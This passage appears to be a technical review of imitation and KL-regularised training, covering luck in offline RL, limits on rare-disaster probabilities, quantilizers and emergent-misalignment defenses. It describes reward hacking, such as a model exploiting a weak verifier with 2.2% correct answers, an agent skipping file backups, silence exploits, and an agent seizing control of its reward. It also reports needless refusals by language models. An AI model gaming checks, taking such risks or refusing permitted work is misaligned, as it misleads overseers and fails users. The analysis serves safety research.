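*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates the problem with a game of three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. The training data came from a policy that chose among the three at random. One of the gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so a third of the runs that earned a reward of 1 used it. An agent that imitated those runs perfectly would average −0.17, however much data it had.

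They then trained agents on this game and two harder ones. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to place a piece in the rightmost column. Half the data came from a near-perfect player and half from a player who kept using that column in the hope of a quick win. The third game was a shortened version of the puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The table gives each method's best average result, out of a maximum of 1. CQL is the value-based offline method mentioned earlier, and ESPER is Paster and colleagues' own remedy.

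| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In 2048, increasing the data from 5% of the records to all five million steps did not improve the Decision Transformer.

ESPER sorts the recorded runs into groups. It trains the group labels to help predict the demonstrator's actions but not what the environment does next, so winning and losing runs with similar actions should end up together. It then computes each group's average return and trains a policy conditioned on that average. In the running example, an ideal grouping would separate gambles from safe choices, and the bad gamble's group would have an average return of 0.7 whether or not a particular gamble won. Paster and colleagues prove that a conditioned policy reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that a run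 reached the goal does not change the odds of what the environment did in that run.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER does not account for randomness in the reward, which is where the randomness lies in the running example. Their method summarises each run's future in a variable z. They train z to carry information about the demonstrator's later actions, but none about rewards or next situations beyond what the history and current action already reveal. A separate network estimates the average return for each value of z. When the agent acts, it samples many values and uses the one with the highest estimate. If training meets these conditions perfectly, the policy's true average return equals the estimate.

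One test of the method was a choice between two slot machines. In one version, the better machine paid 1 90% of the time and the worse one 10% of the time, but the demonstrator used the better machine only 10% of the time. Each machine then accounts for half of the wins, so filtered cloning and return conditioning both choose each machine half the time. The new method, trained on 1,000 samples, came close to the best possible result. It also learned reasonable policies on a simulated frozen lake, where the agent often slips sideways, even when 70% of the demonstrator's actions were random. The Decision Transformer did little better than cloning on this task.

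### Why imitation of success can change too little

In the slot machine case, the agent that copied only successes chose at random, but it still won 50% of the time, compared with the demonstrator's 18%. This was a large improvement, though well short of the best policy.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that if each run either succeeds or fails, a policy that exactly imitates the successful runs never has a lower success rate than the demonstrator, even when chance affects the outcome. A poor action can succeed by luck, but it succeeds less often than a good one, so it makes up a smaller share of the successful runs than of all runs.

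The more common failure under these conditions is that the agent's behavior hardly differs from the demonstrator's. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the demonstrator chooses each equally often. Conditioning on success raises the overall success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement. Both options produce nearly the same number of successes, so the successful records contain almost the same mix of choices as the full set.

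Russo measures how much the choice matters by the action-influence, which is the variance of the actions' success rates under the demonstrator's policy, divided by the square of their average. In any situation, it equals both the relative improvement from changing the next action and the size of the policy change, measured by the chi-squared divergence:

Σ Q(a) · ( P(a)/Q(a) − 1 )²

For the bad gamble, with success defined as a payoff of 3, the cautious demonstrator succeeds 1.8% of the time and the student 90%. The relative improvement is (90 − 1.8)/1.8, or 49, and the divergence is also 49. So the theorem holds, but the student's average payoff is 0.7, compared with 0.994 for the demonstrator.

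The two findings are therefore consistent, because they use different definitions of success. In the definition Russo describes, engineers rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then label each run a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. Maximising the success rate then also maximises the average return, which was the original objective. If −20 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 1, the bad gamble succeeds 90% of the time and the safe action 91.3%. The reckless demonstrator gambles 90% of the time and its student 89.9%, so the student inherits nearly all of the demonstrator's recklessness. With a success threshold of 3, the student gambles every time.

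A moderately high threshold can still be useful. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options, one of which reliably yielded about 0.9, while the others averaged 0.5, with rewards mostly near 0 or 1. Raising the threshold initially helped pick out the reliable option, and the student improved much more than under the faithful definition. When the threshold was raised too far, the filter favoured volatile options that occasionally yielded almost 1, and the student became worse than the demonstrator.

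These guarantees apply to exact imitation with unlimited data. A small set of records can still contain a few lucky gambles and none of the disastrous ones.

### Text without luck, and tools that bring it back

The problem disappears if every action has a certain outcome. The agent can repeat a successful sequence of actions and succeed again, and any difference between the imagined odds and the true ones would carry an infinite penalty. Bhole and colleagues show that the ordinary and success-conditioned solutions are then the same. Most benchmarks for offline learning are nearly deterministic, and Paster and colleagues say this had hidden the problem. On deterministic robot tasks, their method performed about as well as the Decision Transformer.

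When a language model writes an answer on its own and a fixed test scores it, the score depends on the text and not on luck in the environment. Human ratings are less consistent. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which raters agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons, so keeping only the answers with the highest individual ratings can favor answers that happened to get generous raters.

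Luck affects results again when the model uses tools, because websites change, servers fail and other people respond unpredictably. *PEARL* (2026), which trains models to set up optimisation problems for a solver program, notes that runs can fail because of crashes and timeouts unrelated to the quality of the model's work. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5.5 five times on 87 tasks with the same written instructions, and the agent passed between 26 and 35 of them in each run. Some of that variation comes from the agent's own random choices, so it does not measure luck in the environment alone.

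In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a small language model to handle customer requests in a simulated back office, where each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault. To isolate the effect of luck, he ran each of 16 tasks under eight fixed patterns of faults, with eight attempts per pattern. The pattern of faults explained 33–38% of the variation in reward before training and 44–53% afterwards. Luck may explain less of the variation with real tools, because he calibrated the simulator to make luck matter.

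In this kind of reinforcement learning, the trainer compares several attempts at the same task and favours those that scored above the group's average. A careless attempt can beat a careful one because it met fewer faults, but in other groups careless attempts fail and the trainer penalises them. Sakib proves that the average update is correct for one simple version of the method, so luck adds noise to learning but doesn't bias it towards gambles. When all attempts at a task faced the same faults, average final success rose from 61.8% to 66.8%, although the gain in learning speed missed the criterion he had set in advance.

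Filtered cloning works less well on tool-using runs when the test omits part of what matters. Suppose a coding agent skips backing up the user's files in nine runs out of ten. One in ten of the runs that skip the backup destroys the files and fails, and all other runs pass. After the failed runs are removed, 89% of the remaining ones still skip the backup. Even with perfect imitation, engineers would need 21 rounds of sampling and filtering before the agent backed up the files more often than not. If they kept only the fastest successful runs, and skipping the backup saved time, the agent could learn to skip it every time.

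One alternative is to judge how a run proceeded as well as how it ended. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) points out that successful runs may rely on leaked answers or evade the task's constraints, while failed ones may contain good diagnosis and recovery from errors. Its criteria for selecting training runs therefore include whether the agent's actions respond to evidence from its environment. A similar check could reject a run in which the agent skipped the backup but lost no files.

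## What closeness guarantees about rare disasters

Engineers sometimes count on closeness for safety as well as for reliable scores. If a careful person almost never causes a disaster, an agent trained to stay near that person's behaviour should almost never cause one either. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The demonstrator rarely causes a disaster.
2. The reference policy matches the demonstrator.
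3. The agent stays close to the reference policy.
4. Therefore, the agent rarely causes a disaster.

All three premises can be true by the usual measures while the conclusion is false.

### The demonstrator's record

Even if no recorded trip ends in disaster, engineers need records of about three million trips to be 95% confident that a driver causes a disaster on fewer than one trip in a million.

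The rate also applies only to the trips the driver chose to make. A driver who stays at home on icy days may have an excellent record, but that record is no evidence of how safely they drive on ice, and an agent that has to drive every day will encounter ice.

### From a distance limit to a probability

Suppose the first two premises hold, so that the reference policy causes a disaster with probability p = 0.000001 per trip. Let x be the agent's probability of causing one, and let D be the limit on the KL divergence of the agent from the reference policy, summed over all the decisions in a trip.

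To bound x, sort all possible trips into two groups, disasters and everything else. Sorting discards details that might distinguish the two policies, so it cannot increase the divergence between them. The divergence between the two groupings is therefore at most D:

x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln( (1 − x)/(1 − p) ) ≤ D

The limit allows any x up to the largest that satisfies this inequality. The table gives that maximum for two reference policies, one a thousand times safer than the other.

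| KL limit for the whole trip | Reference: one disaster in a million | Reference: one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

A limit of 1 nat allows the agent to cause disasters up to 95,000 times as often as the reference policy. Choosing a demonstrator who is a thousand times safer hardly helps, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of p, the demonstrator's probability of causing a disaster. Guaranteeing that the agent causes disasters at most twice as often as the reference policy would require a limit of about 0.0000004 nats.

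An agent that always causes the disaster, but otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has a divergence of −ln p, or 13.8 nats here. As *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) points out, a limit at or above this value allows the disaster to have any probability. Limits used in practice can come close to this value. The targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used for their writing tasks would let an event this rare happen 48% and 76% of the time, respectively. Small limits per decision also add up, and 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens.

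An agent reaches these worst-case figures only if its reward is higher for a disastrous trip than for an ordinary one. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, the disastrous trip would have to score 5.8 points more before the best policy caused disasters 9.5% of the time. If the reward correctly scores a disaster lower, the best policy causes disasters less often than the reference policy. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the reward wrongly scores disasters higher, which is the case it is meant to cover.

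### Quantilizers and other limits on the ratio

The KL limit is loose because it restricts the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. An enormous ratio has a modest logarithm, so an agent can have one on a small share of trips and stay within the limit. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed and named the quantilizer, a kind of agent that limits the ratio itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea.

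A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by expected reward and keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of that policy's probability. It then picks among them in proportion to their original probabilities. No action, and therefore no event the actions cause, becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. At q = 0.01, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance under the quantilizer.

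This quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats would by itself allow the disaster 38% of the time. A limit on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average ratio instead of its logarithm, is stricter than the KL limit but looser than a cap on the ratio. The quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is 99, and a limit of 99 would allow the disaster 1% of the time. All three measures are related to the Rényi divergences, a family in which higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) finds that bounds based on KL are better for typical events, while bounds based on Rényi divergences are tighter for sufficiently rare ones.

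Some researchers have therefore replaced the KL penalty. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove that this penalty is too weak to stop a language model from exploiting errors in rewards estimated from a fixed set of comparisons. They add a chi-squared term by changing one line of a popular training method, and prove that the resulting model is never much worse than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the choice of β than KL penalties, and often led to higher true reward.

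A quantilizer still inherits the demonstrator's attitude to risk. Suppose a faulty reward leaves out the gamble's losses in the running example, so gambling always ranks first. At q = 0.1, the cautious demonstrator's quantilizer gambles 20% of the time and has a disaster in 2% of its decisions, ten times the demonstrator's rate. The reckless demonstrator's quantilizer gambles every time and has a disaster in 10% of its decisions, and its cap of 90% is too high to protect against this.

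The guarantee also covers only some kinds of error. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides the true reward into the part the designers wrote down and a hidden part. If the demonstrator's average hidden loss is at most k, and the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most k/q, and no other method has a better guarantee. If the hidden part can be very good but only moderately bad, pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. The same analysis covers agents that choose a single action by adding a cloning term to the reward, as TD3+BC does. When actions are continuous, the demonstrator has zero probability of taking any particular action, so the hidden loss from always taking it has no limit.

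Carey tested quantilizers on a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed reward. They did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three, because the reinforcement learners exploited the flaws. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task the guarantee covered.

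In tasks with several steps, the cap holds only if the agent ranks and samples whole plans. If a disaster takes three steps, and the reference policy takes each of them 1% of the time, it completes all three once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.01 could take all three every time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for small, fully specified problems. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem for large models. Engineers can get a similar cap without training by drawing 100 answers from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest score. A disaster can occur only if it is among the 100 draws, so its probability rises at most a hundredfold, but every answer takes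 a hundred times as much computation.

### When the reference policy already exploits a faulty test

Many language models are now trained using automatic verifiers, such as a set of tests for a computer program, which may accept wrong answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines whether a KL penalty keeps these accepted errors rare. It shows that if the agent's KL divergence from the reference policy is K, its rate of accepted errors differs from the reference policy's by at most √(K/2).

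With K = 0.02, the agent's rate differs from the reference policy's by at most 10 percentage points. If the reference policy exploits the verifier 40% of the time, the agent could do so anywhere from 30% to 50% of the time. The agent's rate is sure to be low only if the reference policy's rate and the divergence are both low. For rare errors, the exact inequality above gives a much tighter bound. If the reference policy exploits the verifier once in a million answers, the agent can do so at most 0.29% of the time.

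Moya and colleagues also prove that no method using only the training record, with or without a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Correct and incorrect answers that pass the tests leave identical records, so swapping their labels would not change training.

They demonstrated the problem with a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The model was first trained on examples of which 30% were correct and 30% exploited the verifier. After the model was trained further on the verifier's reward, 99.4% of its answers passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to adjust training, 95.2% of the model's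 answers were correct.

### Closeness to an imitator is not closeness to a person

The second premise, that the reference policy matches the demonstrator, hides a different difficulty. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give a two-line counterexample. Suppose that a person never presses a certain button, while an imitator trained on the person's behaviour presses it 0.5% of the time. Then

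KL(person ‖ imitator) = −ln 0.995 = 0.005 nats

so by the standard that behaviour cloning uses, the imitator is excellent. Let the agent copy the imitator exactly. Its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes does what the person never does.

A better imitator would press the button less often, but Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal one does not rule out trouble in new situations. Their ideal imitator considers every computer program that might describe the person's behaviour. It gives each program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, and it discards programs that the records contradict. Its predictions are the weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

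Some events have never happened in the records, such as the agent's first time working on a public holiday. For every program that describes the person well, a slightly longer one behaves identically until such an event and then does whatever earns the most reward. The records contain no evidence against the longer program, because both have made the same predictions so far. If it is 20 bits longer, it still has about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. So after the event, an agent can switch to maximising reward and be only about 14 nats from the imitator over the rest of its life.

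The theorem is that after any unprecedented event, some policy earns close to the maximum reward while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a limit. That limit depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward, the event and one further number, not on how safe the demonstrator was. More data help only because the simple events will already have happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe, and this provably happens extremely slowly. The result matters for safety if earning nearly the maximum reward requires something harmful, such as the agent seizing control of its own reward, and the agent is capable enough to find that strategy.

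Cohen and colleagues also consider total variation distance, a cruder measure that would protect less well against rare disasters. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A limit of 0.01 on it would allow a 1% chance of disaster even if the reference policy never caused one, whereas any finite KL limit rules out events that have zero probability under the reference policy.

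### A teacher who says nothing

No real system is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral, an openly available model, wrote the student's. The agent's reward was higher when a small sentiment model rated the student's replies as more positive. The reference policy was also Mixtral, which had learned only to predict text.

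An ordinary penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers instead set a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation. They ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it learned too little.

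The trained agents often had the teacher say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, and the sentiment model gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the divergence budget. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so continuing it added little divergence. Compared with shorter conversations with the same total budget, longer ones had about as much silence at 10 nats and more at 20, although their average divergence per token was lower.

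Another language model, GPT-3.5, then compared pairs of conversations and picked which had the better teacher and which had the more complex and unpredictable teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

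If an agent stays within 10 nats of the reference policy and always behaves in a certain way, the reference policy must behave that way with a probability of at least one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student's remarks with repeated silence, as the agent did. They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral had learned to predict, though nobody can measure that distance directly.

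The experiment supports part of the theory. The agent found a simple pattern, silence, that the imitator gave some probability, and the agent could keep to it while staying close to the imitator. But silence is a mild failure. It is also simple whether or not it is rewarded, so the experiment did not test whether high-reward strategies in general are easy to describe.

### An imitator that asks for help

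As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator also weighs possible descriptions of the person, but it keeps a set of the most plausible ones and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

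For example, suppose three plausible descriptions put the chance of gambling at 2%, 1% and zero, and the chance of playing safe at 98%, 99% and 100%. The imitator never gambles, plays safe 98% of the time and asks for help 2% of the time.

If the true description is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An agent then diverges from the person no more than it diverges from the imitator, so any limit on its divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the person. The designers can make the set as likely as they wish to contain the true description, but a larger set means more disagreement and more requests for help.

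If training limits the KL divergence of the agent's behavior from the demonstrator's, the agent never does anything the demonstrator would never do. But it can do rare things far more often. If the demonstrator causes a disaster once in a million trips, a limit of 1 nat still allows the agent to cause one on up to 9.5% of trips.

The remedy is also hard to put into practice. Nobody can compute the imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They hesitate to endorse a small collection of neural networks as a substitute where catastrophe is possible, because the collection might miss a relevant description. The agent also needs a person available to answer its questions. The chance of asking falls over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes is finite, but this does not limit the number of questions. If the chance fell as one over the square root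 of the number of steps, the agent would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and would never stop asking. Some of this difficulty may be unavoidable, since *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that learning by trial and error assumes no single mistake is too harmful.

Readers raised further objections to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* in a LessWrong discussion. One wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another argued that rewards extend to new situations better than behaviour does, because a person can recognise a cure for malaria without knowing the steps that lead to it. A third saw no fundamental reason why normal behaviour should be harder to extrapolate than reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that the constraint could limit a very capable agent, and say they aim for performance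 that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

Their criticism applies to maximising reward near an imitator, not to imitation itself. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would threaten human survival.

### Rewards with extreme errors

Even a tiny KL limit can fail to stop an agent from exploiting a reward whose errors are occasionally enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat an agent's score as its true value plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if large values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed, an agent can raise its average score without limit while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, and its true value need not improve.

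Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. An agent that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15 points, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. An agent that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers gains the same 15 points at a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. This is possible because the size of the error grows faster than the divergence its rarity adds. With this reward, the total Z in the formula for the best KL-penalised policy is infinite, so no best policy exists at any β.

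If errors are light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score. If the errors are also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, lowering β far enough can raise the agent's true value above any given level.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language, using 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one result on random strings was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found none that would raise the average score much for little divergence. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35 nats. The search could not cover every string, so it does not rule out rare extreme scores.

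The theorem may also not describe current training for other reasons. An agent may never find the low-divergence policies in the theorem, and a reward with fixed upper and lower limits, such as pass or fail, cannot be heavy-tailed. But light tails do not guarantee that the penalty is enough. In experiments, quality has fallen as agents moved away from the reference policy, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because errors are not independent of true value.

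Clipping extreme scores removes the heavy tail, but it can also hide real disasters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where very large gains and losses are real and matter. In the running example, clipping every loss at 10 points would raise the bad gamble's average from 0.7 to 1.7. The bad gamble would then look identical to the good one, and the agent would have reason to take it.

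Changing the distance measure avoids this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 prevents unlimited gains for a class of errors that includes some heavy-tailed ones. For the errors in the example above, limiting the chi-squared divergence is enough, because the gain in average score cannot exceed the square root of the product of that divergence and the variance of the score under the reference policy. The variance of the error is 0.75, so with a chi-squared limit of 1, an agent could gain at most 0.87 points from errors alone.

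## Language models: what the reference policy contributes

A language model may be cautious because the reference policy already refuses many requests, because the reward favours refusing, or because training stopped before changing habits in the model's starting weights. These causes are hard to separate in ordinary RLHF, because training starts from a copy of the reference policy and the same safety guidelines often shape both the demonstrations and the ratings.

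### Three sources of the same refusal

In the earlier scoring scheme, raters deduct 10 points for a harmful answer and 1 point for a needless refusal. On average, answering scores 0.45 points higher than refusing if a request has a 5% chance of being harmful, but 0.1 points lower if the chance is 10%.

The table shows how often the best KL-penalised agent refuses in two cases. In the first, answering earns more reward, but the reference policy refuses 90% of the time. In the second, refusing earns more reward, but the reference policy refuses only 10% of the time.

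| β | 5% chance of harm, reference refuses 90% | 10% chance of harm, reference refuses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 23% |
| 0.01 | almost never | over 99.9% |

Lowering the penalty strength β removes refusals that come from the reference policy and adds refusals that come from the reward. Engineers could therefore retrain a cautious model at two values of β to learn whether the reference policy or the reward was responsible. They would also have to train for long enough, because refusals that fade as training continues at the same β came from the starting weights.

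### Refusing harmless requests

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trace much needless refusal to the reward, and ultimately to the annotators who judged the answers. They report that when annotators lack precise safety instructions, their judgements can make a model overly cautious or judgemental in tone. To address this, the researchers write the desired behaviour as a set of small rules, for example that a refusal should not lecture the user. Another language model checks each answer against the rules, and the result becomes part of the reward.

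Each trained model's score, out of 100, combined how often it avoided forbidden content with how often it avoided needless refusals. The model trained with rules scored 97.1, and a model trained on human safety ratings scored 91.7. Adding the rules to a reward model that tended toward over-refusal also reduced needless refusals. Changing the reward therefore changed how cautious the models were, as in the second column of the table.

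Later work at OpenAI changed what the reward measures. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that safety training had taught models to either answer a request fully or refuse it. This works badly for questions in biology or computer security whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. Their reward multiplies a score for the answer's safety by a score for its helpfulness. Suppose a flat refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, a general explanation scores 1 and 0.6, and detailed dangerous instructions score 0 and 1. The products are 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so the general explanation earns the highest reward. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, and Yuan and colleagues found that it made answers safer and more helpful.

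Neither project tested how much the reference policy contributes to needless refusals. Both show that the reward can create or remove these refusals, but not how many a cautious reference policy would restore if the penalty for departing from it were strong.

Older models varied widely in how often they refused to answer a harmless question. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) asked each of 30 models 180 times whether, as an investor, it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving. The largest Llama 2 chat model declined 165 times and GPT-4 declined 162 times, while GPT-3.5 declined 51 times and one coding model never did. Safety training cannot explain all of this, because GPT-J, an early model without it, also failed to state a preference 113 times.

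### Attitudes to gambles before and after alignment

The same study is the best-known evidence that alignment makes language models averse to financial risk. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, each on about 60 question-and-answer pairs for a single aim (harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty). They fine-tuned a fourth copy on all three sets. They then repeated the question about risk attitude and asked each model how much of $10 it would bet on a gamble with equal chances of doubling the stake or losing it.

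| Model | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-loving | Average stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 15% | 4% | 81% | $6.98 |
| Harmless | 0% | 100% | 0% | $5.00 |
| Helpful | 1% | 99% | 0% | $4.98 |
| Honest | 33% | 66% | 1% | $4.62 |
| All three | 98% | 2% | 0% | $1.82 |

The percentages exclude refusals. The paper's introduction describes the starting model as mostly risk-neutral, but its table lists the model as 81% risk-loving, and the later text matches the table. A different version of Mistral 7B, included in the survey of 30 models, was 58% risk-neutral. The baseline matters because a move from risk-loving to risk-averse is much larger than a move from risk-neutral to risk-averse.

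The gamble has an average gain of zero, so a risk-averse investor should stake nothing, and a risk-neutral one has no reason to prefer any amount. The drop from $6.98 to $1.82 is therefore a move towards caution. The same shift appeared in a more realistic choice between American shares and government bonds. Given figures from recessions, the starting model put 43% into shares and the model tuned on all three aims put in 4%. Given figures from other periods, they put in 54% and 35%. When told to be risk-loving, the tuned model still staked less than the starting model.

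The study describes fine-tuning on examples but no KL penalty, so the caution came from the fine-tuning data or from how the model generalised from that data. The results therefore don't show that a KL penalty passed caution on. How the caution arose is unclear, because only the combined sets of examples made the model mostly risk-averse.

A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how it would invest. Across the 30 surveyed models, those that refused more often also staked less, but in this experiment fine-tuning made a model more averse to gambles and less inclined to refuse. The starting model declined the question about risk attitude 29 times out of 180, and the model tuned on all three aims declined once.

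Later comparisons found much smaller changes. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. Higher scores mean more risk-taking. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.8 before instruction tuning and 25.6 after, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 26.9 before and 22.7 after. Both tuned models were slightly more cautious, but all four scores were in the test's average band.

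Instruction tuning had a clearer effect on how far a prompt could move the answers. When the prompt called for boldness or caution, the original Llama model's score ranged from 21.4 to 31.2, and the tuned one's from 14.7 to 42.2. A measurement under one neutral prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave when a user or developer asks for a particular attitude.

The tuned models were also more predictable. Wang and colleagues had the models choose between pairs of lotteries and fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices. The best function predicted 70% of the original Llama model's choices and 94% of the tuned one's. For Qwen the figures were 75% and 83%. Some of the original models' inconsistency may reflect trouble following the instructions, but a more consistent reference policy still passes on a larger share of its risk attitude under a KL penalty. An instruction-tuned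 model could therefore have nearly the same average attitude as the original and still have more influence on an agent trained to stay close to it.

Comparisons between original and tuned models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which compares the forecasts of such models, warns that the difference reflects the combined effects of RLHF, instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on answer format. Meta does not release the versions in between, so outsiders cannot test Llama after each stage.

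The most recent measurements cover more models, but only after training. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated average returns and standard deviations. A typical pair might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The twelve included GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and open models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. All were risk-averse, though to different degrees. This is compatible with the average scores on the planners' test, since a person of average risk tolerance is usually somewhat risk-averse too.

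For the open models, Buchanan and Foster measured preferences directly from the model's internal scores for the answers "A" and "B", rather than inferring them from repeated choices. The difference between the two scores is the log-odds of choosing one answer over the other, and a KL penalty carries these log-odds into the agent. The models ranked investments consistently and always preferred one with a higher return and lower risk. But moving an option to another position, or adding a third option that was plainly worse than the others, could change the strength of their preference. A reference policy may therefore rank risks consistently while the strength of its influence on an agent varies with how the prompt presents the options.

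Fine-tuning aimed directly at risk attitude produces much larger changes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), one model's score on questions about risk aversion rose from 0.53 to 0.95. The small shifts in the before-and-after comparisons therefore show only that general instruction tuning had little effect on the two tested families, not that risk attitudes in language models are hard to change.

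### A penalty that keeps a safe model safe

The closest thing to a direct test of the reference policy comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm to someone who asks an everyday question about their life.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tried to prevent this by using a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original, safe version. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate the answers in four datasets of 6,000 harmful examples each, covering code, law, medicine and security, and applied the penalty on the same examples. The harm was subtle, such as plausible but dangerous medical advice.

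After training, the model answered 24 general questions many times, and another language model judged the answers. Without a penalty, 4% of the answers were misaligned after training on code, 25% after law, 20% after medicine and 26% after security. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the rates fell to between 0.4% and 2.2%, a reduction of at least 90% in each case. The original model's rate was 0.08%. A larger model with 32 billion parameters showed similar reductions, although on the legal data the rate fell only from 41% to 6%.

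The table gives the share of misaligned answers after training on the medical data at different penalty strengths, which shows how much misalignment the penalty prevented.

| Penalty strength | General questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

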